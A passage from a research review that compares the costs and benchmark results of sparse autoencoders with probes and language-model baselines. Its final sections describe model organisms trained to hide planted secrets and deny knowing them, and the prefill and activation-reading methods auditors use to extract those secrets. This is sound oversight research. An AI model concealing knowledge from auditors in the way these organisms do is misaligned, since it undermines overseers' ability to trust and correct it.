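*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of a single SAE. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations. Training on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.95 million batches, so it would keep the eight chips running for about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $390. Running Gemma 2 9B as far as layer 20 to produce the activations would take about one and a half times as much compute as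 training the SAE, which would bring the total to about $1,000.

Training the whole collection took 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. At the same price and efficiency, that 20% comes to about 270,000 chip-hours, or $540,000. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the collection's training at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Neither figure includes salaries.

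Storage complicates the estimate, because activations for one position in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. That may hold for a company with its own hard drives, but at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, 100 tebibytes would cost about $2,200 a month, more than running the whole model over the 8 billion tokens again. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoided storage by generating activations during training, but two SAEs of different sizes at the same position then each need their own pass through the language model.

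Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) involved storing about five times as much data as the first collection. It also includes models that read several layers at once, whose parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. The team started these from already trained single-layer models to save training time. The paper still describes good SAE collections as costly compared with probes and steering vectors.

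### What labels cost

An SAE's latents need descriptions before anyone can look up a concept. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

Most of the saving comes from scoring. In the older method, a language model estimates a latent's activity at every token, which takes about 24,000 prompt tokens for five examples. In EleutherAI's method, the model identifies only which of the five texts activate the latent, which takes under 800. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces five scoring techniques that take less compute than the previous standard, including one that scores the effects of intervening on a latent.

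At EleutherAI's lower rate, labeling one SAE with 131,000 latents would cost about $115, and labeling all of Gemma Scope's more than 30 million latents would cost about $26,000. But cheap labels can move costs from *S* to *u*. When EleutherAI asked a model to write texts that matched a label, the texts often failed to activate the latent. Users who rely on such labels therefore have to check them on every task.

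### What a concept costs without an SAE

*AxBench* reports that generating a training example costs less than $0.00006. At that rate, the 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent, and the examples for 16,000 concepts cost less than about $140. These totals are overestimates because half the examples are negatives, which the steered model generates itself and all concepts share.

This price covers only the text. Difference-in-means also requires activations for the examples, which would add about 0.2 cents per concept for Gemma 2 9B at 200 tokens per example. Steering costs more because finding the best strength takes 140 rated answers per concept. SAE steering requires the same search, so the cost of that search appears in both *c* and *u* and cancels out.

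Other omissions are harder to quantify. No person checks the examples, and a task that requires real medical records or confidential messages may not allow synthetic ones. The list of concepts also relied on earlier work, because it came from SAEs that someone had already trained and labelled.

Even so, an SAE can hardly compete at these prices. If *S* is $1,100 for training and labelling one SAE, *c* is 1.1 cents, and looking up a latent by its label costs nothing, the SAE breaks even after about 100,000 concepts. More than three quarters of its latents would each have to match a different useful concept. The SAE would also detect those concepts less well, since latents chosen by label did much worse than difference-in-means in AxBench's detection test.

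Choosing each latent with labelled examples removes most of that deficit, but the SAE then needs the same 144 examples as the competing method. This makes *u* at least as large as *c*, so the SAE never breaks even. The same is true of the SAE probes in the classification experiments, which used the same labels as the dense probes. In these cases, an SAE is justified only if it gives better results or needs fewer labels.

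The answer changes when labels are expensive. Suppose experts charge $2 to label a text, a probe needs 500 labels, and an SAE user needs only 50 to confirm that they have the right latent. Then *c* is about $1,000 and *u* is about $100.

| Case | *S* | *c* | *u* | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples; latent chosen by label | $1,100 | 1.1 cents | 0 | About 100,000 |
| Synthetic examples; latent chosen with the examples | $1,000 | 1.1 cents | Slightly over 1.1 cents | Never |
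| Expert labels; one SAE | $1,100 | $1,000 | $100 | 2 |
| Expert labels; all of Gemma Scope | $570,000 | $1,000 | $100 | About 630 |
| Expert labels; published SAE treated as free | 0 | $1,000 | $100 | 1 |

Staff time can matter as much as labels. With synthetic data, a fair comparison depends more on measuring staff time than on the price of compute. If looking up a latent saves one minute of work by someone paid $60 an hour, the saving is $1 per concept, and the first break-even point falls from 100,000 concepts to about 1,100. If checking the latent takes a minute longer than generating examples, the SAE never breaks even.

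### Whose costs to count

Whether a published SAE counts as free depends on who is deciding. The engineer with the chatbot can ignore what Google DeepMind spent if a public SAE exists for her model, because her choice will not change that spending. A laboratory considering a collection of SAEs for its next model has to count all of *S*, as does anyone asking whether the field's investment in SAEs was worthwhile. The same rule must apply to the competing method. AxBench published its examples for 16,000 concepts, so the next user gets those free as well.

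The cost of SAEs includes failed runs. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations partly so that they could retrain with different sparsity settings. They note that generating activations during training would have been more attractive if they had known the right settings in advance. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), standard training on one kind of activation left more than 99% of the latents permanently inactive. Research time probably costs more than compute, since five researchers for a year would cost more than the estimated $540,000 for Gemma Scope's compute. But supervised methods can also fail at first. AxBench's steering vector, for example, worked well only after a second paper and many tuning runs. A comparison should include development costs for both kinds of method or for neither.

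The cost of fine-tuning an SAE for one task belongs in *u*. Smith and colleagues recommend taking an SAE trained on ordinary text and fine-tuning it on a little chat data. If the resulting SAE is used for every later task on the chat model, the cost of that fine-tuning belongs in *S*. But if an SAE is trained mainly on text about one subject for a particular task, as in Anthropic's bioweapons experiment, most of its training cost belongs to that task.

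The last choice is how long to assume an SAE stays useful. Google's *Gemma Scope* page offers separate collections for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models from two generations, but only one of its SAE sets was made for an instruction-tuned model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) then trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, which are closer to what companies deploy.

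A fine-tuned model does not always need a new SAE. He and colleagues tested their SAEs on instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and found no significant loss of reconstruction quality except at the last layer. This is weaker evidence for practical tasks, because chat fine-tuning improved Smith and colleagues' probes.

A new generation of models requires new SAEs and new probes. The texts labelled for the old probes can be reused, but the descriptions of the old SAEs' latents cannot. In the expert-label example, a company that replaces its model twice pays the $1,100 three times but saves the $900 in labels only once per task, so the break-even point rises from 1.2 tasks to 3.7. Researchers face less of this cost because they can keep studying an old model. Several of the 2026 studies that tested SAEs still used Gemma 2.

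### Are there enough tasks to share the cost?

The best argument for spreading the cost is that nobody knows in advance which tasks will come up. A probe for a new kind of misbehaviour can't be trained until someone has noticed the behaviour and collected examples, while an SAE is ready beforehand. In an exchange that Marks copied into the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, one researcher calls unsupervised learning the only way to learn something new. If an SAE reveals a fault that probes would not have been trained to find, *c* is the cost of finding that fault another way, which may be very high, rather than the cost of a probe.

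The argument is stronger for public collections because many users share *S*. If 500 projects use Gemma Scope, each one's share of the estimated compute is about $1,100. Lieberum et al. released it because the cost of training was limiting research outside industry, and He et al. also wanted to spare others from repeating the training.

Sharing a cost only helps if the SAE is good enough to use. Suppose it works on a share *p* of tasks, and the user has to pay for the task-specific method on the rest. The average saving per task is then *pc* − *u*, and the break-even point becomes

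*n* = *S* / (*pc* − *u*)

In the 113-task classification study, adding SAE probes changed the choice of method on about one task in eight. If *p* is one eighth, the SAE in the expert-label example breaks even after 44 tasks instead of two. If *u* were also $125 instead of $100, it would never break even. One eighth is a high estimate of *p*, because those changes in method did not improve average test performance.

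Another participant, replying to Marks, raises the same doubt about finding unexpected faults. SAEs may suggest useful hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but it is unclear whether they do so better than methods that need no large training run first. For known concepts with easily obtained labels, the published evidence gives little reason to train a new SAE. Whether training one is worthwhile for unforeseen tasks remains open, because classification and steering benchmarks test only concepts chosen in advance.

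### Cheaper dictionaries

Smith and colleagues suggested that researchers with practical aims might accept somewhat worse SAEs for a lower up-front cost. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, training four SAE designs on three language models with 5 million to 500 million activations. Even at 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, and probing with one latent stayed close to the 500-million-token reference. More data did not reliably improve several other scores.

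The latents themselves were much less stable. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE, and counted a strict match only if both the encoder and decoder directions were very similar. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents matched at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. Lack of data cannot explain all of the mismatch, because SAEs trained on identical data from different random seeds also learn different latents. But someone who wants to publish a claim about a particular latent, or reuse its label after retraining, has less room to cut training data than someone who only needs a working classifier.

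The experiment also reduced compute by less than it reduced the number of activations. The researchers kept between 1% and 10% of the activations from each batch of text, but the language model still had to process the discarded tokens. With random selection, one could use less text instead. Training on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion would cut the $1,000 estimate to about $60, and the $115 for labels would then be the larger part of *S*. The SAE would still need about 16,000 concepts to break even against AxBench's synthetic examples.

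*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) avoids training altogether. Its dictionary consists of activations from the model itself, which the method collects as follows:

1. Take a new activation and try to rebuild it from a few entries already in the dictionary.
2. If the error is above a threshold, add the activation to the dictionary. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat with the next activation.

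The method replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, which rebuilds an activation by picking the dictionary entry most correlated with it, subtracting that entry's contribution, and repeating on what remains. This lowers *S* but increases the compute needed for each use, because a simple implementation searches the whole dictionary once for every entry it picks, while an SAE's encoder does one pass.

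AxBench's dictionary of 16,000 supervised directions, one per concept, is a third approach. It is cheaper than an SAE, and researchers can add a concept without retraining the rest, but it can't replace an SAE for discovering concepts.

### A format for reporting costs

A comparison should state one-off, per-task and per-query costs separately, so that readers can calculate the total for their own number of tasks. It should give physical quantities such as tokens, chip-hours, labelled examples and staff hours alongside money, because prices change quickly. *DLM-Scope* (2026) is a good example of how to report one-off costs. For each language model, it lists the number of training tokens, the number of SAEs, the storage per SAE, the training time and the hardware.

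The table below applies the format to detecting a concept at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using the estimates above. Every row except the last is for a model that is already running.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per concept | Operations per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | None | 144 examples and their activations, about 1.1 cents | About 7,000 |
| SAE latent chosen by label | About $1,000 for training and $115 for labels | Time to search and check labels | About 7,000 |
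| SAE latent chosen with examples | About $1,000 for training | Slightly over 1.1 cents | About 7,000 |
| Separate 9B model with a prompt | None | Time to write the prompt | About 18 billion |

A full report would add failed runs, tuning trials and staff hours for each method. It would also identify who funded the one-off training and which model versions the SAE fits.

The SAE figures in the last column depend on the SAE's design. Each latent in Gemma Scope has its own threshold, so a monitor can compute one without the others. A TopK SAE has to compute all its latents to find the most active ones, which takes about 0.9 billion operations per token with 131,000 latents. He and colleagues avoid this by converting their TopK SAEs to fixed thresholds after training, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

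Without such a conversion, heavy use can reverse the result. If each task involves *Q* tokens, and *q*<sub>c</sub> and *q*<sub>u</sub> are the costs per token of the task-specific method and the SAE, the break-even point is

*n* = *S* / [(*c* − *u*) + *Q*(*q*<sub>c</sub> − *q*<sub>u</sub>)]

Computing the full dictionary costs about $8 per billion tokens at the assumed price. An SAE that saved $900 in expert labels compared with difference-in-means would lose that saving after about 110 billion tokens.

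## Discovery tasks: finding concepts that nobody has labelled

Classification and steering benchmarks start with a concept that someone has already named, such as harmful intent or apple trees. Defenders of SAEs object that these benchmarks leave out the main purpose of SAEs, finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Since 2025, several groups have tested SAEs on such discovery tasks. SAEs clearly outperformed other methods in the early results, but stronger competing methods have since matched or beaten them.

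### What the complaint says

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected that the post's test started from a well-defined human concept. The commenter wrote that a linear probe is "in some sense the optimal tool for the job" when there are clean positive and negative examples.

The linear probe and the SAE probes in that test were trained on the same labels. The linear probe had an advantage because it could use any direction that fitted the examples, while an SAE probe could use only latents that were fixed before anyone chose the task. In a discovery task, nobody has labels for the concept, so neither kind of probe can be trained to find it.

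Peng, Movva and colleagues turned this complaint into a general argument in a position paper, first posted in June 2025 and published in 2026 as *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They write that SAEs lost on tasks where the concept is an input and did well on tasks where it is an output. They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

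A flawed latent does less harm in discovery than in detection. If a latent for surprise misses half of all surprising headlines, a detector built on it will miss them too. But a researcher who has read the latent's description no longer needs the latent. They can ask a language model to label each headline as surprising or not, then test whether the surprising ones get more clicks.

### Does the distinction sort the results?

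Peng and colleagues count concept detection, steering and the removal of dangerous knowledge as tasks that involve known concepts, and hypothesis generation and Anthropic's work on how a language model produces its answers as tasks that involve unknown ones. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and interventions confirmed this. Peng and colleagues describe no competing method for this example, so it shows that such tools can discover something, but not that they do so better than the alternatives.

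The sorting has exceptions. Goodfire's personal-information probe and some of Tillman and Mossing's monitors did well on known concepts, and Peng and colleagues say they don't mean to rule such uses out. In a more revealing exception, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), texts were run through Llama 3.3 70B and each was described by the maximum activity of each SAE latent. One task was to find texts with a property that the user describes in words. For "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary text embeddings (vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together) returned a passage about loops, while the SAE returned a passage that kept repeating itself. Across six datasets, the SAE generally matched or beat the embedding methods.

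The user in that task knows the concept but has no labelled examples of it. Whether labels are available therefore seems a better way to divide tasks than whether the user knows the concept. Even without labels, though, a prompted language model is a strong baseline for an SAE. Jiang and colleagues could not test one as a baseline because it supplied the correct answers. In AxBench's detection test, where neither method used labelled examples, the prompted model clearly outperformed the SAE.

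Even if the distinction between known and unknown concepts accounted for every result, the tests on known concepts would still matter. The engineer with the chatbot already knows that she wants to detect harmful intent, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge the view that most important problems are like hers. Researchers also promoted SAEs for more than discovery. In the discussion of the Smith post, a member of Google DeepMind's team recalls hopes that SAEs would also represent concepts crisply and decompose activations completely. He or she calls finding unknown unknowns promising but "a weaker claim alone". The tests on known concepts were a reasonable check on the broader claims. The claim about discovery needs its own baselines, because people were finding unexpected patterns by reading examples and clustering texts long before SAEs existed.

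### Finding faults in a dataset

The question-mark latent is the best-known example of discovery with an SAE. Smith and colleagues noticed it while listing the latents whose average activity differed most between their harmful and harmless prompts. They then checked the data and found that some harmless prompts were questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts.

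Kantamneni and colleagues also found faults this way. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But they then got similar results with an ordinary linear probe:

1. Train the probe on the suspect dataset.
2. Run it over a large collection of general text.
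3. Read the texts with the highest scores.

If a probe trained to recognise harmless prompts is run on general text and responds most strongly to questions, whatever their subject, its training data probably have a fault. The top-scoring prompts in the dataset itself wouldn't show which property the probe had learned, because they would be both harmless and questions.

This baseline removes the need to train an SAE, but it is unclear whether it is equally good at discovery. An analyst who has learned of a fault from a latent will recognise it more easily in the probe's top texts. A fair trial would give the latents to one analyst and the probe's texts to another, with equal time and no hint of the fault. Smith and colleagues did not run such a trial, and only speculate that the probe would have revealed the same faults. The SAE may also keep an advantage when a dataset has several faults,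 since each could have its own latent, while a probe combines them into one score.

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, a chat model, for pairs of latents that were active together more often than expected. They found that mathematical prompts with lists tended to go with "hope" in the answer, because many of the answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned this fault and sometimes wrote the phrase even in answers to coding questions. When they asked a language model directly for correlations, it missed this one. However, the Tulu 3 paper documents the phrase as a formatting instruction, so reading the documentation would have been a competitive baseline.

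### Generating hypotheses about texts

The most systematic evidence for SAEs comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates, and proposes concepts that predict it:

1. Turn each text into an embedding and train a small SAE on these vectors.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that leaves exactly as many latents as the user wants hypotheses.
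3. Show a language model texts that activate each chosen latent strongly and weakly, and ask it to describe the difference.

Labels exist for the outcome but not for the concepts. The method uses an SAE to study text rather than to explain the internals of a model.

Since the regression selects latents but the researcher wants descriptions, a description has to match its latent closely. Movva and colleagues prove how closely. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

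|*S*(description) − *S*(latent)| ≤ (1 − *m*) / *r*

where *m* is the lower of the description's precision and recall as a predictor of the latent's activity, and *r* is the share of texts without the property, again using the lower of the two figures. Suppose headlines that activate a latent beat their rivals 70% of the time and other headlines 50%, so *S*(latent) is 0.20. If *m* is 0.9 and 5% of headlines have the property, the two values can differ by at most 0.1 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105, so the description still separates headlines by at least 0.095. If *m* is 0.75, the limit is 0.26 and the description might predict nothing. Most of the successful headline hypotheses had an *S* of about 0.1 to 0.16, so the guarantee helps only with very accurate descriptions, and each description needs a test of its own.

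For that test, every method proposed 20 hypotheses. A language model then marked which held-out texts fitted each one. A method's score was the number of hypotheses that contributed significantly to a single regression on all 20. Using a single regression penalises a method for proposing the same idea twice.

| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Cost for the speeches |
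|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Units of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Topics, formed by clustering embeddings | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model that reads labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs, the SAE method, produced 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, against 24 for the next-best method. In another experiment, the outcome depended on five hidden topics in Wikipedia articles. HypotheSAEs recovered these topics with an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods. On the topics of Congressional bills, BERTopic scored almost as well as HypotheSAEs (0.65 against 0.67), and its descriptions were closer to the true topics.

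BERTopic had only one success on headlines, probably because topic models mostly group texts by subject. Each example pairs two headlines for the same article, so their subjects hardly differ and the wording decides which one wins.

Two other choices favoured the SAE method. Movva and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe latents, but ran HypoGeniC with its default model, the weaker GPT-4o-mini. They also tuned the SAE on validation data but used default settings for HypoGeniC. However, they allowed the competing methods up to 50 times the cost and running time.

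### Stronger competitors

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* on ten tasks, again including headlines and speeches in Congress. The same language model proposed hypotheses for both methods, and they measured how accurately GPT-4o could predict the outcome from those hypotheses. On data from a new source, where available, HypoGeniC beat HypotheSAEs on eight tasks, tied on one and lost on one. GPT-4o also beat HypotheSAEs on seven tasks when it predicted the outcome without any hypotheses.

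Dataset size may explain part of the reversal. Five of the tasks had fewer than about 1,000 examples, which is very little for training an SAE, and the only task on which HypotheSAEs beat HypoGeniC was the largest, with 40,000 speeches. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of discovery, since a researcher learns nothing new from a language model that predicts well without hypotheses. But in Sengupta and colleagues' own system, one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them and returns the results. This system beat HypotheSAEs on all ten tasks.

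A similar reversal happened in model diffing, the search for differences between two models' behaviour. Jiang and colleagues compared SAE latents with a language model that read pairs of answers and summarised the differences. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average and cost two to eight times less. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved language-model method did about as well as the SAE.

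Kempf and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had measured how much more often a behaviour appears in one model's answers than in the other's. If a hypothesis applies to a share *f* of the answer pairs and names the right model in a share *a* of those, this difference is

*f* × (2*a* − 1)

A behaviour that appears in 5% of pairs and always identifies the right model scores 0.05. A behaviour that appears in every pair but is right 52.5% of the time gets the same score, though it is almost useless for telling the models apart. Kempf and colleagues therefore report how often a behaviour appears (*f*) and how often it identifies the right model when it does (*a*) separately, on 500 prompts held out from both methods.

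The two methods tended to find different things. When comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables, but the SAE method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. In another pair of models, only the language-model method detected that one gave much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496. Neither method found that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user is female, because the assumption almost never showed in its answers.

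Comparisons with clustering depend on what the user wants to find. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Clustering ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money or time. Clustering only the SAE latents related to step-by-step reasoning grouped them by how the solutions were written. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions assigned texts to the correct SAE cluster 68% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the ordinary clusters. The SAE clusters were less distinct, but they captured the differences the researchers were looking for.

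### How to score discovery fairly

These reversals show how much a discovery result depends on the rules. A fair test needs hidden ground truth, meaning differences that the organisers plant without telling the analysts. Without it, a test can show that proposals are correct but can't count the differences a method missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scoring.

A fair comparison also gives each method the same number of proposals. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches instead of 20, the number of significant ones rose from 15 to 33, but the share fell from 75% to 33%. Jiang and colleagues compared methods less evenly in their search for planted correlations. They hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while the language model found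 them only in some of ten reshuffled versions of the data. But the language model could name at most ten correlations at a time, while the SAE method ranked nearly two billion pairs of latents. A user would have to read through the most promising pairs.

When a method makes many proposals, some are likely to pass a significance test by luck. If none of its 20 proposals is true and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at *p* < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of 0.0025, which lowers the chance to about 5%.

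This works only if the tests use new data. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 meaningless latents and tests the best 20 on the same texts. About 50 of the 1,000 will pass at 0.05 by chance, so all 20 will look significant, and two or three will pass even at 0.0025, the threshold corrected for 20 tests. If the researcher tests the 20 on held-out texts instead, that correction is enough. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) instead pairs the search over many concepts with statistical tests designed for many concepts.

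Held-out data can't reveal a flaw that is also in the training data. In Sengupta and colleagues' experiment, HypotheSAEs reported that "I ask unanimous consent" marks Republican speakers. Speakers from whichever party has the majority tend to use the phrase, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the effect reversed. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) lets researchers control for factors like the majority party when they select latents, but only if they think of those factors first.

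To see how the rules affect a verdict, suppose organisers plant five differences between two sets of chatbot answers. Three analysts each get one method, two hours and the same half of the data, and submit 20 proposals each. A judge checks each proposal on the other half of the data without knowing which method produced it.

| | SAE | Language model asked directly | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
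| Proposals | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pass at 0.05 on the data used for the search | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Pass at 0.0025 on held-out data | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Distinct ideas among those | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Planted differences found, out of 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The SAE leads before the judge merges duplicates, such as "more pipe characters" and "more hyphens in tables". After merging, the language model leads by one idea and one planted difference, which is too little to rank the two methods. If the organisers repeated the test on 20 datasets and the totals were 80 and 60 out of 100, the gap would be about three standard errors. The report should list confirmed ideas that match no planted difference separately instead of counting them as errors, because the two sets may also differ in ways the organisers did not intend.

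The two-hour limit matters because the methods require different amounts of reading. An analyst using an SAE may spend most of the time checking whether descriptions fit their latents, while an analyst using a language model gets finished sentences. Without a limit, either method can look better because its analyst spent longer on the task.

### Known problems that data cannot isolate

How much these results matter depends on how much of interpretability's value comes from discovery. Marks expects only about 35% of that value to come from unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to come from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition", as in the SHIFT experiment.

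Peng and colleagues' distinction doesn't cover this case. The concept is already known, so finding it is not a discovery task, but a supervised probe can't learn it reliably because no labels separate it from another concept. A fair test would give every method data in which the two concepts always occur together, along with a written description of the one to find, and score the methods on data in which the concepts occur separately.

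The doubt raised in reply to Marks was that developers could put the same effort into creating better data. This suggests a baseline with a matched budget, in which one team inspects latents and another spends the same number of hours writing examples that separate the concepts. For gender and profession, the second team would probably do better, because anyone can write a biography of a male nurse. It would have more trouble separating what a model believes from what it thinks people believe, because it would need questions on which the model is right and people are wrong. People can't label those questions correctly until they have discovered their own mistake.

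## Models with planted secrets: internals against black-box querying

Researchers can check whether a method has found a hidden fact only if they know what the fact is, so they can plant one themselves. They teach a model a fact and train it to use the fact in its answers but deny knowing it when asked. They then give an auditor, usually another language model, the output of one method at a time and test whether the auditor can identify the fact.

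White-box methods should have a good chance of finding a planted secret, because a model whose behavior depends on the secret must represent it somewhere in its activations. But one prompt may elicit the secret even when another gets a denial, so the result of the comparison depends on how hard the researchers try to extract the secret with black-box methods.

### Three planted secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model organism. One follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits.

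| | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Trained behaviour | Gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it | Follows a Base64 instruction in the prompt but won't reveal it | Answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it |
| Examples that teach the secret | 300 | 43,092 | 500 |
| Examples that teach concealment | 150 | 5,000 | 225 |
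| Auditor | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
| Auditor's task | Name the word in one guess | State the instruction; the best of five guesses counts | Choose male or female |

The auditor knows what kind of secret to look for and sees one prompt with the model's reply. In the baseline, it sees nothing else. The auditor is always smaller than the model it audits, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than they are.

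The researchers tried four kinds of black-box methods: asking direct questions designed to trick the model, starting the model's reply for it, having the model write the user's next message, and giving it long prompts with many examples of an assistant revealing secrets.

The main white-box methods were SAEs and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to activations from a middle layer, which shows the words the model would predict if it stopped there. For SAEs, the researchers ranked latents by their average activity multiplied by log(1/*d*), where *d* is how often the latent is active in general text. This puts latents that respond to almost anything near the bottom. The auditor received either descriptions of the top latents or the words closest to those latents' directions.

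On ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint or a question about exercise, the white-box methods helped the auditor in most settings. As a check, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same methods to the original models, which had no secret. The output from those models either did not help the auditor or was misleading, except that Llama's existing ability to decode Base64 helped slightly with the hidden instruction. The gain on the trained models therefore came from something they had learned in training.

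When the prompt directly demanded the secret, starting the model's reply for it and sampling the user's turn each succeeded over 90% of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs did better than the transcript alone but worse than these two methods. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct demand without using its secret, so the secret can be read from the activations only some of the time. White-box methods did best on the secret word.

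A latent's closest words were generally more useful to the auditor than its description. For example, in the model whose secret was "gold", one latent's closest words were forms of "yellow", but its description was about yellow fever.

### How much depended on wording and access

The researchers tried ten ways of starting the reply for each kind of model. For the hidden instruction, all ten scored at least 98%. For the user's gender, they scored between 45% and 88%, averaging 59%, where guessing would score 50%. Someone who tried only one of the gender wordings would probably have concluded that the method barely works.

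Cywiński and colleagues chose the best wording for each kind of model on a separate set of prompts, so the test prompts played no part in the tuning. But an auditor of an unfamiliar model can't choose a wording this way, because scoring the candidates requires knowing the secret. A more realistic test would choose the wording on a model trained to treat its user as a woman, for example, and test it on one trained to treat its user as a man. The white-box methods benefited from similar knowledge. The researchers chose the layer for the Gemma models by experiment and read activations at positions that suited each secret, such as the words "I" and "my" for the user's gender.

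For the secret word, all ten wordings scored 0% in tuning. Asking for the word in another language did not help on its own, but success rose sharply when the researchers also started the model's reply. They suggest that training had suppressed the English word, so the model could still reveal its translation. Without this combination, only methods that use the model's internals would have seemed able to reveal the word reliably. Adding random noise to the activations made starting the reply more effective for the secret word, but less effective for the other two secrets.

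Other choices may have held back the white-box methods. The SAEs were trained on the original models, and for Llama a public SAE existed for only one layer. The small auditors also did poorly when given more than about 50 latent descriptions at once, so the researchers had to split some work into stages. A stronger auditor might have used the same information better.

The term "black-box" also covers different levels of access. Writing the start of the model's reply or sampling the user's turn requires control over text that many chat services do not let customers edit. An outside auditor with only a chat window could be unable to use the two strongest methods, although neither requires access to activations.

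### Traces of narrow training

A model trained on a few hundred conversations about one word may carry traces of that word everywhere, including in text unrelated to the game. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 model organisms, including six with secret words. They ran each trained model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

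*δ*<sub>j</sub> = mean(*h*<sub>j</sub> in the trained model − *h*<sub>j</sub> in the original model)

Here *j* is one of the first five token positions. The researchers then translated *δ*<sub>j</sub> into words and used it to steer the trained model. In a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". Steering made this model respond to an unrelated request with text about baking cakes.

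GPT-5 received these results and could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as GPT-5 with prompts alone, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

A white-box method can therefore appear to detect a secret when it is detecting a side effect of how researchers planted it. Testing the method on the original model does not rule this out, because that model has neither the secret nor the side effect. A better control is to test it on the trained model with unrelated text. If the secret word still appears in the method's output, the method may not be detecting the model's use of the secret.

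Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. When they removed the difference from the trained models' activations, the models did worse on their training data and better on other text. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, but some models then learned the planted property less well.

Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models on examples that either taught a secret or taught the model to conceal it. Such narrow training may have distorted both sides of their comparison, since it can make a secret easier to read from activations and also suppress the word that black-box methods try to elicit.

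### Concealment that nobody planted

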